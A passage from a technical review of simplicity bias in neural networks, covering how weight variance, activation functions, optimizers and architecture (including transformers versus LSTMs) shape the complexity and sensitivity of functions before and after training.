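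But the total probability at each level of complexity had changed greatly. At σ_w = 1, a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any Lempel-Ziv complexity across most of the range. At σ_w = 8, nearly all random networks computed complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a prior proportional to 2^(−K) cancels the growth and makes the total probability about the same at every K. If the prior falls more slowly than that, the total probability increases with K.

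Suppose the prior is proportional to 2^(−0.8K) and K runs up to 128. The simplest function is then about 7 × 10³⁰ times as probable as any one of the most complex functions, but the most complex functions together are about 50 million times as probable as the simplest.

The 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues), describes the bias of ordinary networks as strong enough to counteract the growth in the number of functions. The 2025 version says that the bias "exactly counteracts" this growth. The evidence for "exactly" is a nearly flat histogram of one approximate measure on 128-bit strings, which seems like weak support for the stronger claim.

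The change in the prior carried over to training. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, from 1,000 random starts per target. When the target was simple, networks with σ_w = 8 did much worse on the other 64 inputs than those with σ_w = 1. The networks with σ_w = 8 usually settled on functions more complex than the target, while those with σ_w = 1 usually settled on simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. In a test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 trained networks, no solution had a complexity below about 70 at σ_w = 8 or above about 70 at σ_w = 1.

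### Whether practical networks are chaotic

Mingard and colleagues call the σ_w = 8 network "artefactual", and its weights are eight times as large as under Xavier initialization. At that setting, χ is about 4.5 for a wide tanh network, so ten layers would multiply a small enough squared distance between two inputs by about three million.

Such settings make deep networks harder to train, because gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers in the ordered regime and blow up in the chaotic regime. In the standard theory, as *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) summarizes it, gradients are stable only at the edge of chaos. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) found that how well networks 300 layers deep and 300 units wide trained depended on how close they were to criticality, including on CIFAR-10. Xavier initialization puts a tanh network without offsets at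 the edge of chaos. Very deep plain networks that train successfully are therefore unlikely to start far into the chaotic regime.

Shallower networks can still fit the training data at larger σ_w. Mingard and colleagues did this easily with ten layers at σ_w = 8. They also sampled ten-layer tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images at σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 2, measuring complexity by how many images lie near a decision boundary. Complex functions were far more probable at σ_w = 2. At this σ_w, χ is only about 1.36, but it compounds to a factor of 22 over ten layers. Larger σ_w and more layers both raised the error on new images in networks of 200 units per layer trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

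Finite width may move the edge of chaos to a slightly larger weight variance than infinite-width theory predicts. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) finds that the logarithm of the distance between two nearby inputs drifts by ln χ + a/N per layer, where N is the width and a is a negative number that depends on the activation function. Earlier calculations had found no shift of this order, although simulations had shown the edge at a larger weight variance in narrower networks. For a network of 40 units with χ = 4.5, a would have to be about −60 to stop the distance from growing, so the correction matters mainly for networks that are already near the edge.

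The transition also occurs in architectures other than fully connected networks. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows numerically that weight variance also controls the onset of chaos in LSTMs and similar recurrent networks. It cites work by Cowsik and colleagues that found an analogous transition in deep transformers. Neither study measured the complexity of the functions computed, but the results suggest that weight size could matter in these architectures for the same reason.

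The simplicity bias therefore holds for ReLU networks at any weight variance and for tanh networks near their usual variance, but not for all networks. In a ten-layer tanh network, changing the scale of the weights by about a factor of two is enough to remove it.

### Networks that favour one class before training

Part of the difference between ReLU and erf has little to do with chaos. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) gave untrained convolutional networks photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Networks with ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small region, usually put nearly all the photographs in one class. That class varied from one draw of the weights to the next. Networks with tanh and average pooling usually split the photographs about evenly.

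For a wide network with one hidden layer, no offsets and normally distributed inputs centred on zero, they proved that this guessing bias appears exactly when a hidden unit's output has a nonzero average over the data. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its average is positive. The random output weights combine these averages into a constant that shifts the network's score equally for every input. Tanh and erf are odd functions, so their averages are zero. Subtracting a suitable constant from ReLU removes the bias. Inputs that aren't centred on zero can create it in a network that otherwise has none.

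Francazi and colleagues measure the effect with a ratio γ, the variance of the shift over random weights divided by the variance of the output over the data. On Boolean inputs, the shift is the degree-0 term, so γ is the degree-0 share divided by the combined share of all higher degrees. For the ReLU network that Yang and Salman sampled, γ is 0.84/0.16, or about 5, and without offsets it is about 1.

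When the outputs are normally distributed over the data, γ = 1 makes every split between the two classes equally likely, and a larger γ favours lopsided splits. This fits the theorem that a perceptron with inputs of 0 and 1 is equally likely to output 1 on any number of data points, because rewriting each input as (1 + s)/2, with s equal to −1 or 1, divides the weighted sum into a constant part and a varying part with the same variance.

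Depth can amplify the guessing bias but can't create it. Francazi and colleagues proved that γ grows without limit as layers are added to a ReLU network, which is another consequence of correlations approaching 1. An erf network without offsets has γ = 0 at every depth.

An erf network without offsets always has an entropy of 1, whatever the size of its weights, like the perceptron with inputs of −1 and 1. With small weights it is also close to linear, so most of its variance is at degree 1. Such a network has a strong bias towards low degree but none towards low entropy. Someone who measured only entropy would conclude that erf removes simplicity bias, even at weight variances where average sensitivity shows a strong bias.

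Training usually has to undo an initial preference for one class, because a network that puts everything in one of two classes is only 50% accurate on balanced data. Francazi and colleagues found that a stronger initial bias took longer to disappear. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) found that the loss function also affects how quickly the bias disappears. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, corrected the imbalance quickly, while a loss that gives little signal for classes with low predicted probability let the favoured class dominate.

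### Choosing the activation function to get a kernel

If the activation function shapes the prior this strongly, one can work backwards from a desired prior. Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed how to do so with one hidden layer and no offsets, for inputs of equal length. They write the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, φ = Σ b_k h_k. These polynomials have a convenient property: if two standard normal variables have correlation u, the average of h_k of one times h_j of the other is u^k when j = k and 0 otherwise. The conjugate kernel is therefore

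K(u) = Σ b_k² · u^k.

Setting b_k to √a_k or −√a_k gives a kernel with coefficients a_k. Every kernel that a wide fully connected network of any depth can have on such inputs has this form, so a network with one hidden layer can match any of them with the right activation function. To test this, Simon and colleagues designed a network with one hidden layer that learned a wine-quality dataset much as a ReLU network with four hidden layers did.

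With h₇ as the activation function, the construction gives K(u) = u⁷, and the correlation between inputs that differ in one of seven bits drops to 0.095 after a single layer. But the parity of all seven bits receives only 0.6% of the variance, less than the 1.6% it has in a uniformly random odd function. Yang and Salman's theorem holds here too. An activation function designed for high degree produces something close to white noise, but it never produces a preference for parity.

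The same method works for the neural tangent kernel, which describes training in the lazy regime. For inputs x and x′, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output on x. In the one-layer case it equals Σ (1 + k) · b_k² · u^k. The factor of 1 + k gives higher powers more influence than they have in the conjugate kernel, which describes training only the last layer. Yang and Salman found the same tendency in deeper networks. When they trained networks on polynomials of various degrees, training just the last layer was clearly better than training all layers only when the target was constant.

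Simon and colleagues then designed a network for parity on 11 bits, training on half of the 2,048 inputs. A ReLU network with four hidden layers got 29% of the other half right, worse than guessing, because it tends to give the same answer for inputs that differ in one bit, and under parity those inputs always have different answers. The designed network had one hidden layer and used a multiple of sin(6z) as its activation function. Its kernel is odd and almost zero for inputs that differ in one bit, so in theory it should learn nothing from these neighbours and do better than guessing only when the input with every bit flipped was in the training set. That would give 75% accuracy.

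Networks with the activation functions 10·sin(6z) and ½·sin(6z) were both close to white noise before training. After training, the first averaged 82%, while the second learned an exact rule and reached 100% in every run. The two functions have the same kernel apart from a factor of 400, so the kernel can't explain the difference. Simon and colleagues leave it as an open problem that needs ideas beyond kernel theory. The smaller multiplier could explain it, because it gives smaller initial outputs, which favour rich training.

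## Whether complexity before training predicts complexity after it

Simon and colleagues' two parity networks were both close to white noise before training, but only one learned the exact rule. Networks that look equally complex at the start can therefore end up computing different functions. Teney and colleagues argue that an architecture biased toward complex functions before training will tend to learn more complex ones, and that it generalizes best when this bias suits the target. The parity result doesn't refute this weaker claim.

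### Matching a network to its target

One way to adjust the preferred complexity is to put a constant multiplier α inside each activation function, so that a layer computes φ(α(Wx + b)). For tanh, Gaussian and sine networks, raising α makes the untrained function more complex, as larger weights do.

They then trained four-layer networks to classify lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. To label each list, they divided its sum by M and assigned 1 if the remainder was at most M/2 and 0 otherwise, so the pattern of labels repeats every M steps as the sum grows. The three versions of the task used M = 10, 7 and 4, so the target's frequency was 2.5 times as high at M = 4 as at M = 10.

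ReLU networks solved only the version with M = 10. On the other two, they fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions at the right α, and for the Gaussian the best α rose each time the target's frequency did. This is the pattern the claim predicts. Other activation functions failed at every α, so a suitable level of complexity is not enough for good generalization.

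In a second experiment, the networks could rely on either of two features. Each image showed an MNIST digit beside a band of uniform grey, which Teney and colleagues call its colour. The network had to output a number between 0 and 1 proportional to the digit. The colour also indicated this number, with some noise, except in 3% of the training images, where it was random. The networks were then tested on two sets of images, one with the colour randomized and the other with the digit randomized.

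With a small α, the networks learned the colour more easily. Reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate α and then fell. It fell fastest in networks with sine activations, whose complexity also rose fastest. A network set up for very complex functions is apparently as poorly suited to recognizing digits as one set up for very simple functions.

The scores are 1 minus the average absolute error, and Teney and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance. If all ten digits are equally common, however, a network that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.72, and one that relies entirely on the colour scores about 0.63 when the colour is random. The scores that separate the two strategies therefore lie in a narrow range near the top of the scale.

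Both experiments also keep α in the network throughout training, so it changes the starting function and every function that training can reach from there. The results therefore show that the architecture affects the outcome, but they can't show that the complexity of the starting function does.

### Shuffling the trained weights

In another test in *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues examined what training does to the weights. They trained small networks to reproduce a photograph from a fraction of its pixels, then shuffled the trained weights within each layer. This produced random networks with the weight sizes of trained ones but without their pattern of connections.

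After the weights were shuffled, ReLU networks returned to their initial low complexity, so they had stored the details of the photograph in precise combinations of weights. Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks stayed more complex than at the start, so part of what they learned was in the sizes of the weights alone. The average size changed surprisingly little, but the distribution went from uniform to long-tailed, with more and more large weights.

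For these activation functions, the complexity that random weights produce depends on the sizes of the weights as well as the architecture. Training changes those sizes, so the complexity changes too, and a measurement at initialization gives only its starting value.

The result for ReLU networks was less expected. Their untrained functions are equally simple whatever the size of the weights, but their trained functions differed visibly depending on the size of the initial weights. Teney and colleagues suspect that large initial weights make it hard for training to reach a complex solution. The difference between lazy and rich training would also produce such an effect. On either explanation, measuring complexity before training would not have revealed the effect.

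### Starting frequencies and the speed of learning

There is one setting in which the untrained network predicts the course of training exactly. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, analysed a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ a_i · σ(x − i/n).

The n hidden units all have the same activation function σ, shifted along the line in equal steps. Training changes only the output weights a_i. How fast it goes depends on the overlaps between units,

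M_ij = ∫ σ(x − i/n) · σ(x − j/n) dx.

Each eigenvalue λ of this matrix corresponds to one component of the error. After ℓ steps of gradient descent at a safe step size, that component has been multiplied by (1 − λ/λ_max)^ℓ, so the network is slow to reduce components with small eigenvalues.

ReLU units overlap heavily because each one stays active from its starting point to the end of the interval. With n units, the largest eigenvalue is therefore about n⁴ times the smallest. For 100 units, this means the slowest component takes about 100 million times as long to learn as the fastest. The slow components are the ones that oscillate rapidly.

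Hong and colleagues then replaced ReLU with a "hat", a triangular bump that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and is zero elsewhere. If the bumps are two steps wide, each overlaps only its immediate neighbours. A bump's overlap with itself is 2/(3n) and with each neighbour 1/(6n), so away from the ends of the interval the eigenvalues lie between 1/(3n) and 1/n. The slowest component therefore takes only about three times as long to learn as the fastest, however many units there are.

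If the output weights start as independent random numbers of equal variance, the untrained function's variance along each component is proportional to that component's eigenvalue under the conjugate kernel, which also governs training when only the last layer changes. A frequency with less variance in the untrained function is therefore learned proportionally more slowly in such training.

Once all the layers train, the prediction is no longer exact, so Hong and colleagues tested it. They trained networks with 8,000 hidden units to fit sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). The tanh and ReLU networks learned the lowest frequency first and the highest last, but the hat network showed no such order.

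The comparison isn't entirely fair because the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.8 in the hat network and 0.1 in the other two. Scaling all the weights and offsets of an untrained ReLU network doesn't change the shape of its function, but it does for a tanh network. With a standard deviation of 0.1, most tanh units are nearly linear over the whole range of inputs, and larger weights might have helped the network learn the higher frequencies sooner. Hong and colleagues also found a preference for low frequencies in networks with sine activation functions. Their simplified model can't treat these networks because shifted copies of one sine wave only add up to another wave of the same frequency.

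These results show the order in which networks learn frequencies. A network that learns all frequencies at the same speed may generalize well or badly, depending on the target. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the hat activation function improved image classification, so a weaker preference for low frequencies is not necessarily harmful.

### Gradient descent as sampling from the prior

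Louis's group has a more general reason to expect untrained networks to predict trained ones. If training picked functions in proportion to their prior probability, the chance of ending at a function f that fits the training set S would be

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the prior probability of f and P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. Mingard and colleagues compared this with what training does in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained standard networks to zero training error many times over and estimated P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD or one of its variants ends at f.

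A tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the probability under both measures, and the two probabilities correlated well even among these functions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler "to first order", with second-order differences that depend on the optimizer.

Noise in SGD's gradient estimates is one possible reason that complexity before training would predict complexity after it. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), if this noise had the same strength in every direction and everywhere in the space of weights, SGD would follow a Langevin equation, which describes a particle that drifts downhill while being pushed at random. At a "temperature" of 1, such a process visits weights in proportion to their Bayesian probability.

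Real training doesn't satisfy this condition. As a network comes to fit every example, each example's gradient shrinks, and so does the batch noise. Full-batch gradient descent, which generalizes about as well, has no batch noise.

The argument therefore has to rest on large differences in prior probability. If two functions fit the data and one is 10 billion times as probable as the other under the prior, an optimizer that favours the less probable function by a factor of 1,000 will still find the more probable one 10 million times as often. When prior probabilities differ this much, the prior decides the outcome as long as training is roughly unbiased.

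By the same reasoning, the prediction should fail when the leading candidates have similar prior probabilities, because a modest bias in the optimizer can then decide between them. A correlation across many orders of magnitude is also a weak test, since the optimizer's probability of finding a function can differ from the prior probability by a factor of ten without changing the correlation much.

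The evidence fits this division. Mingard and colleagues made a large change to the prior of a tanh network, raising the weight variance to make it much less biased, and the trained functions became more complex too. In the experiment with seven sources and seven destinations, SGD and simplified Muon reached different functions from the same architecture, so the prior couldn't have predicted which function each optimizer would find.

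### Activation functions fitted to one task

If preferred complexity carries over to trained networks, choosing an activation function for a task should bring the complexity of the learned function closer to what the task needs. Teney and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the activation functions they had learned from data. They measured a trained network's complexity by following its output along a straight path between two training examples with different labels. They subtracted the straight line between the outputs at the two ends, then added up the changes in what remained, so a linear model scores 0.

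When networks had to output the class of an image as a single number, accuracy rose with complexity, which it did not do for ordinary classification. The gains differed greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with the activation function learned for it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
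| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

Complexity is not all that matters, since an activation function learned on one of these datasets can lower accuracy on another. The one learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST to 57.6%. Averaged over all four datasets, three of the four learned functions did worse than ReLU.

Some of the gain may also have come from easier training. On Fashion-MNIST, a network with a single hidden layer reached 53.1% accuracy with ReLU and 57.2% with an activation function chosen for its results on held-out data. An activation function chosen only to reduce the training loss did nearly as well, at 56.7%.

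The best level of complexity varied across tabular datasets. Some favoured simple functions, and ReLU did well on them, while others favoured complex ones. Teney and colleagues also added small random changes to the weights of trained networks. The functions at weights near the most accurate model were much more complex than those near the ReLU model, and more complex than the most accurate model itself. The researchers take this to mean that complex functions are more abundant in that architecture's space of weights. This is a version of the random-weights measurement made around trained weights instead of at initialization, so it avoids the problem that weights change size during training.

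Activation functions also affected which features a network used. On collages of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, like those Shah and colleagues used, a ReLU network again relied on the digit alone. Teney and colleagues learned one activation function to favour the digit and another to favour the photograph, and each made the network rely more on the half it favoured. The effect partly faded with enough training, as the networks returned to relying mainly on the simple features, so using the photograph depended on stopping early.

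The learned functions had a more lasting effect on modular arithmetic tasks. On these tasks, ReLU networks often fit the training data long before they generalize, a delay known as grokking. For addition modulo 27, a network with a learned activation function converged about ten times faster, and the delay essentially disappeared. Unlike ReLU networks, however, some of these networks lost accuracy on new examples after they had generalized. Teney and colleagues have no explanation for this.

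### The same method in transformers

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the method to small transformers similar to GPT-2. They replaced GELU with a learned curve. They also replaced softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, with a formula that contains another learned curve. They optimized the curves on held-out data, sharing them across several networks with different random weights. Finally, they froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch.

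On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic modulo 7, the new transformers converged two to three times faster than standard ones, even though the standard ones used the highest learning rate that kept training stable. On several tasks, the results also varied less between random starts. Most of the benefit came from replacing GELU. The attention curve added little and was hard to optimize.

The gains on language were small. The table shows how accurately two-layer models predicted the next token in *TinyStories*, a collection of machine-written children's stories.

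| Activation function | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (linear layers) | 59.9% |
| GELU | 63.7% |
| Learned | 64.3% |

GELU already provides most of the benefit a nonlinear function can bring here. The largest gain over GELU at any model size was 2.4 percentage points, and most gains were below one point. Relative gains were somewhat larger on computer code.

Transfer between algorithmic tasks was poor. An activation function learned for one task often made a transformer perform worse than the standard design on another, except between closely related tasks such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. This does not necessarily contradict the 2025 results, in which learned activation functions helped across 22 algorithmic tasks. Those tasks all combined two symbols into a third, whereas the transformer tasks ranged from copying a sequence to matching parentheses.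 The 2026 comparison also measured accuracy after a fixed number of steps, between 150 and 3,000, so it partly reflects how fast the networks learned.

The transformer study is indirect evidence because Teney and colleagues measured speed and accuracy, not the complexity of the functions before or after training. The curves learned for *TinyStories* looked like short bursts of a sine wave, and almost every attempt to make them more symmetrical made the models worse. Such small changes would probably barely change a measure of average complexity.

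### How long the starting weights matter

A measurement at initialization can only predict a trained network if training preserves what it measures. Das and colleagues found that initialization scale kept a large effect on ResNets trained with plain SGD, but not on those trained with Adam. With plain SGD, accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest.

They explain the difference between the optimizers with a model that has only two weights, a and b, and the loss (abx − y)². Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes. Suppose the target requires ab = 1. Starting from a = 3 and b = 0, training ends at about a = 3.02 and b = 0.33. Starting from a = 0.1 and b = 0, it ends with both weights close to 1. Both solutions fit the data, but the final weights still depend on the initial ones.

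Three things wear this record away: the finite size of the steps in SGD, weight decay, and the separate step sizes that Adam gives each weight. Das and colleagues measure the accumulated strength of each over K steps. With learning rate η, batch size b and weight decay λ, these are roughly

- Kη²/b for the finite steps of SGD,
- Kηλ for weight decay,
- Kη for Adam and similar methods.

When the learning rate η is low, η² is tiny, so plain SGD achieves little even after very long training. The table shows how the accuracy gap between the best and worst scales changed.

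| Training of the nine-layer network | Accumulated strength | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.001, b = 128, 300 epochs | Kη²/b ≈ 0.0007 | about 26 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | Kη²/b ≈ 0.01 | about 26 |
| SGD, η = 0.01, b = 16 | Kη²/b ≈ 4.7 | 9.7 |
| SGD, η = 0.01, b = 128, λ = 0.001 | Kηλ ≈ 0.9 | 17.4 |
| SGD, η = 0.01, b = 128, λ = 0.005 | Kηλ ≈ 4.7 | below 1 |

The formulas come from simple models, and Das and colleagues offer them as a way to organize the results, not as a theorem about ResNets. But they do explain why 5,000 epochs of training did not close the gap.

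Das and colleagues argue that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the prior, because the training recipes that erased the effect of initialization also generalized best.

Their experiment can't quite support this, because the ResNets use batch normalization. It works across a batch of images and, like layer normalization, cancels any change in the scale of a layer's weights. In the last layer, a change of scale only multiplies the scores and doesn't affect which class has the highest score. Networks at all 25 scales should therefore have had nearly the same prior over functions.

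The scale does change the effect of each training step. If a normalized layer's weights are c times larger, its gradient is c times smaller, so an SGD step changes the weights by 1/c² as much relative to their size. This relative change is 625 times smaller at the largest scale than at the smallest. With Adam, it is only about 25 times smaller, because Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient. This is consistent with another finding, that SGD took much longer to fit the labels at large scales, while Adam's time was nearly constant.

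The study is therefore good evidence that networks with the same complexity before training can be very different after it. It doesn't show that the prior is unimportant, because the prior barely varied.

### A complex start or a complex architecture

Researchers who train networks to represent single images have long seen that networks with high frequencies at initialization also learn high frequencies better. According to Teney and colleagues, Ramasinghe and colleagues concluded in *How You Start Matters for Generalization* that complexity at initialization causes complexity after training. Teney and colleagues instead propose that both have a common cause, which is that the architecture makes certain functions abundant in the space of weights, so random initialization and gradient descent both tend to produce them.

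Separating the two explanations requires changing the starting function without changing the architecture. Teney and colleagues did this by pretraining ReLU and tanh networks on high-frequency sine waves, then training them on lower-frequency waves with a different orientation. If a complex start causes a complex result, traces of the high frequencies should remain.

Traces of pretraining lasted longer in the tanh networks than in the ReLU ones. When the researchers shuffled the pretrained weights before the second round of training, the traces vanished from the ReLU networks at once but persisted in the tanh networks, consistent with the shuffling results for the photograph. With enough further training, they disappeared from both. Teney and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiments stopped too soon, and they say that their own results disprove the causal claim.

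That claim is too strong for experiments they describe as preliminary. The starting point can still matter even if its effect fades, because practical training often stops long before the effect disappears completely. The result would also be weak evidence of the architecture's preference if the training points for the new sine waves were densely spaced, since fitting them would force any network to lose the old high frequencies. The test needs gaps in the data, where a network could keep those frequencies and still fit the training points.

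How long the traces last may also depend on the optimizer. The other image experiments in *Neural Redshift* used Adam, which in the ResNet study removed the influence of the starting weights far faster than plain SGD at a low learning rate. With plain SGD, removing the traces could take longer than anyone would train a network.

The common-cause explanation fits the ReLU results better, because a ReLU network returns to simple functions even when it starts at a complex one. For tanh, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because the size of the weights is part of the starting point and also determines which functions are common near it. A tanh network that starts with large weights therefore has, in effect, a different prior until training changes their size.

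## Whether transformers prefer less sensitive functions than other networks

Transformers struggle to learn parity, which an LSTM can compute by processing the bits in order and tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd. Yet transformers have replaced LSTMs in most practical work on language. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggested that transformers are biased toward functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit flips, and that many practical tasks require such functions. "Sensitivity" below means average sensitivity divided by input length, so a uniformly random function has a sensitivity of about 0.5.

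### Untrained networks on bit strings

Bhattamishra and colleagues drew random weights for transformers and recurrent networks and measured each network's sensitivity, mostly on strings of 20 bits. They drew 75 to 1,000 networks for each combination of depth, width and other settings. They sampled the weights in four ways: from a uniform distribution between −10 and 10, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and with the uniform and normal versions of Xavier initialization. Besides the bits, the transformers read a classification token, a fixed extra symbol whose final vector gives the answer.

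With weights drawn from either of the wide ranges, most transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs were much more sensitive, though still less so than random functions. With Xavier weights, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers were only somewhat less sensitive than the LSTMs.

In the uniform scheme, adding layers made both architectures more sensitive, but 12-layer transformers were still far less sensitive than one-layer recurrent networks. Transformers became less sensitive as they got wider or the strings got longer. LSTMs' sensitivity didn't change much with width and stayed high even for 200-bit strings.

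The researchers also searched for networks that compute parity on five bits. Drawing uniformly from all five-bit functions gives parity less than once in two billion draws. Among ten million small LSTMs with uniformly drawn weights, about one in 30,000 computed parity, while none of ten million transformers did. The transformers' true rate is therefore very probably below three in ten million, about a hundredth of the LSTMs' rate. It could still be well above the rate for uniformly drawn functions, so the search doesn't show that transformers compute parity less often than those functions do.

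### How the range of weights affects the comparison

The wide ranges affect the two architectures differently. An attention layer scores each pair of positions by multiplying two vectors, both of which grow with the weights. At a width of 64, weights with a standard deviation of 10 produce scores that typically differ by thousands, compared with about 1 under Xavier initialization. Attention proportions depend exponentially on the scores, so each position copies almost entirely from a single position. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw this pattern in their random transformers and suggest it may explain the low sensitivity, because theorists have shown that such "hard" attention can't compute highly sensitive functions.

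In an LSTM, large weights push the gates close to 0 or 1 and can make the network chaotic, so changing one input bit can alter every later state. With Xavier weights and no bias terms, the gates stay around one half. Each step keeps only about half of the old state, so an input bit from ten steps back has little effect on the output. This forgetting probably explains some of the LSTM's low sensitivity under Xavier initialization.

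The results at ±10 are therefore little evidence about how normally initialized networks behave. But the transformers' low sensitivity does not depend on that range. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) drew weights uniformly between −1 and 1, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and from both Xavier schemes. They sampled 500 transformers per scheme and tested them on strings of 100 bits. Under every scheme, the vast majority of strings had few or no bits that changed the transformer's answer when flipped individually.

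Average sensitivities this close to zero imply that most of these transformers produced the same output for nearly every string. The study is a partial replication, since it included no recurrent networks.

### Training on random labels

The fairest comparison on bit strings uses trained networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs with similar numbers of parameters, both starting from Xavier weights, to fit random labels on 1,000 strings of 40 bits. Both became more sensitive during training, but the transformers ended up much less sensitive than the LSTMs. The result held across 15 datasets, with 100 models trained on each.

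Functions with very different sensitivities can fit all the training labels, because the data almost never include two strings that differ in only one bit. Two random 40-bit strings differ in 20 places on average, and a training string usually differs in about ten places from even the closest of the other 999.

Neither the ±10 range nor a difference in size can explain this result. Hahn and Rofin, in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, argue that transformers sensitive to many input positions occupy isolated points in the space of weights, which biases training toward less sensitive functions.

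### Sparse functions and noisy data

If transformers prefer low sensitivity, they should do well on functions that depend on only a few input bits. A function of k out of n bits has a sensitivity of at most k/n, so the parity of four bits out of 40 has a sensitivity of 0.1, while the parity of all 40 has a sensitivity of 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested both parities and other sparse functions, and in many experiments gave some of the training strings the wrong label.

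| Task | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggled to fit or generalize | Generalized easily |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | Generalized, even with 5–20% wrong labels | 100% on training strings, about 50% on new ones |
| Random function of 5 bits out of 50, 10% wrong labels | Generalized perfectly on all 10 datasets | 100% on training strings, below 75% on new ones |
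| Majority of 5 bits out of 50 to 200, 10–30% wrong labels | Near-perfect on new strings | Below 75% on new strings at the longer lengths |
| Copying one bit out of 100 to 700, 10–30% wrong labels | Near-perfect on new strings | Below 75% on new strings at the longer lengths |

On four-bit parity with some wrong labels, the transformers' training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they had learned the rule and ignored the wrong labels. Some transformers began to fit the wrong labels after much longer training. LSTMs that overfitted learned functions far more sensitive than the target. With stronger regularization, the LSTMs either still overfitted or no longer fit the training data.

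These results fit a preference for low sensitivity, but Bhattamishra and colleagues say this preference doesn't directly explain the results. Full parity needs only two memory states, whereas sparse parity also requires an LSTM to track its position in the string. Copying one bit out of 700 may require remembering it for hundreds of steps, which is hard for an LSTM even when the function is simple.

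Another experiment also suggests that each architecture learns what it can compute easily. The first bit of each 30-bit string determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits (full parity) or of four of them (sparse parity). LSTMs fitted every training example but generalized only on full parity. Transformers fitted about 75% of the examples and generalized only on sparse parity.

The transformers' advantage also has limits. With 1,000 training examples, they overfitted four-bit parity in every run, and the researchers couldn't get them to generalize well when five of 100 bits were relevant. Both architectures learned full and sparse parity on strings of up to 20 bits. They also performed similarly when the researchers inserted irrelevant symbols that made the strings vary in length.

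Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found a similar advantage for transformers when they randomly flipped input bits instead of labels. They trained each architecture 300 times per task, with varying settings. Transformers and LSTMs both learned sparse majority reliably from 2,000 examples without noise, but with modest noise the median transformer beat the best LSTM.

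However, transformers usually failed on random sparse functions, although their accuracy on new noisy strings was close to the best possible. The noise can cause this. Suppose a function outputs 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 25%. When all three noisy bits are 1, the chance that the original bits were all 1 is only 0.75³, or about 42%. The best prediction from noisy bits is therefore always 0, which is wrong for one clean string in eight. Any learner that fits the noisy data as well as possible will learn this constant, whether or not it prefers simple functions. Parity and majority (over an odd number of bits) avoid the problem because the best prediction from noisy bits is the function itself.

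### Images and text

Nobody can flip a single bit of a sentence in a meaningful way. To measure sensitivity on real data, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, divide each input into T tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of words. They add random noise to one token at a time and check whether the network's prediction changes:

S = (1/T) Σ_t Pr[the prediction changes when token t receives noise],

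averaged over the training inputs. A network with a sensitivity of 0.05 changes its prediction for 5% of such changes to a token.

The image experiments compared vision transformers (ViTs), which apply attention to image patches, with several convolutional and fully connected networks. The text experiments compared LSTMs with RoBERTa, a transformer language model. Both were trained from scratch and had the same number of layers. The text tasks were to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether two Quora questions are duplicates (QQP).

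| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-simple 0.0014, ViT-small 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829, DenseNet-121 0.3673 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ViT-small 0.0098 | Convolutional 0.0453, fully connected 0.0505 and 0.0559 |
| ImageNet, pretrained models | ViT-L/16 0.0191 | ConvNeXt 0.0342 |
| MRPC | RoBERTa 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP | RoBERTa 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

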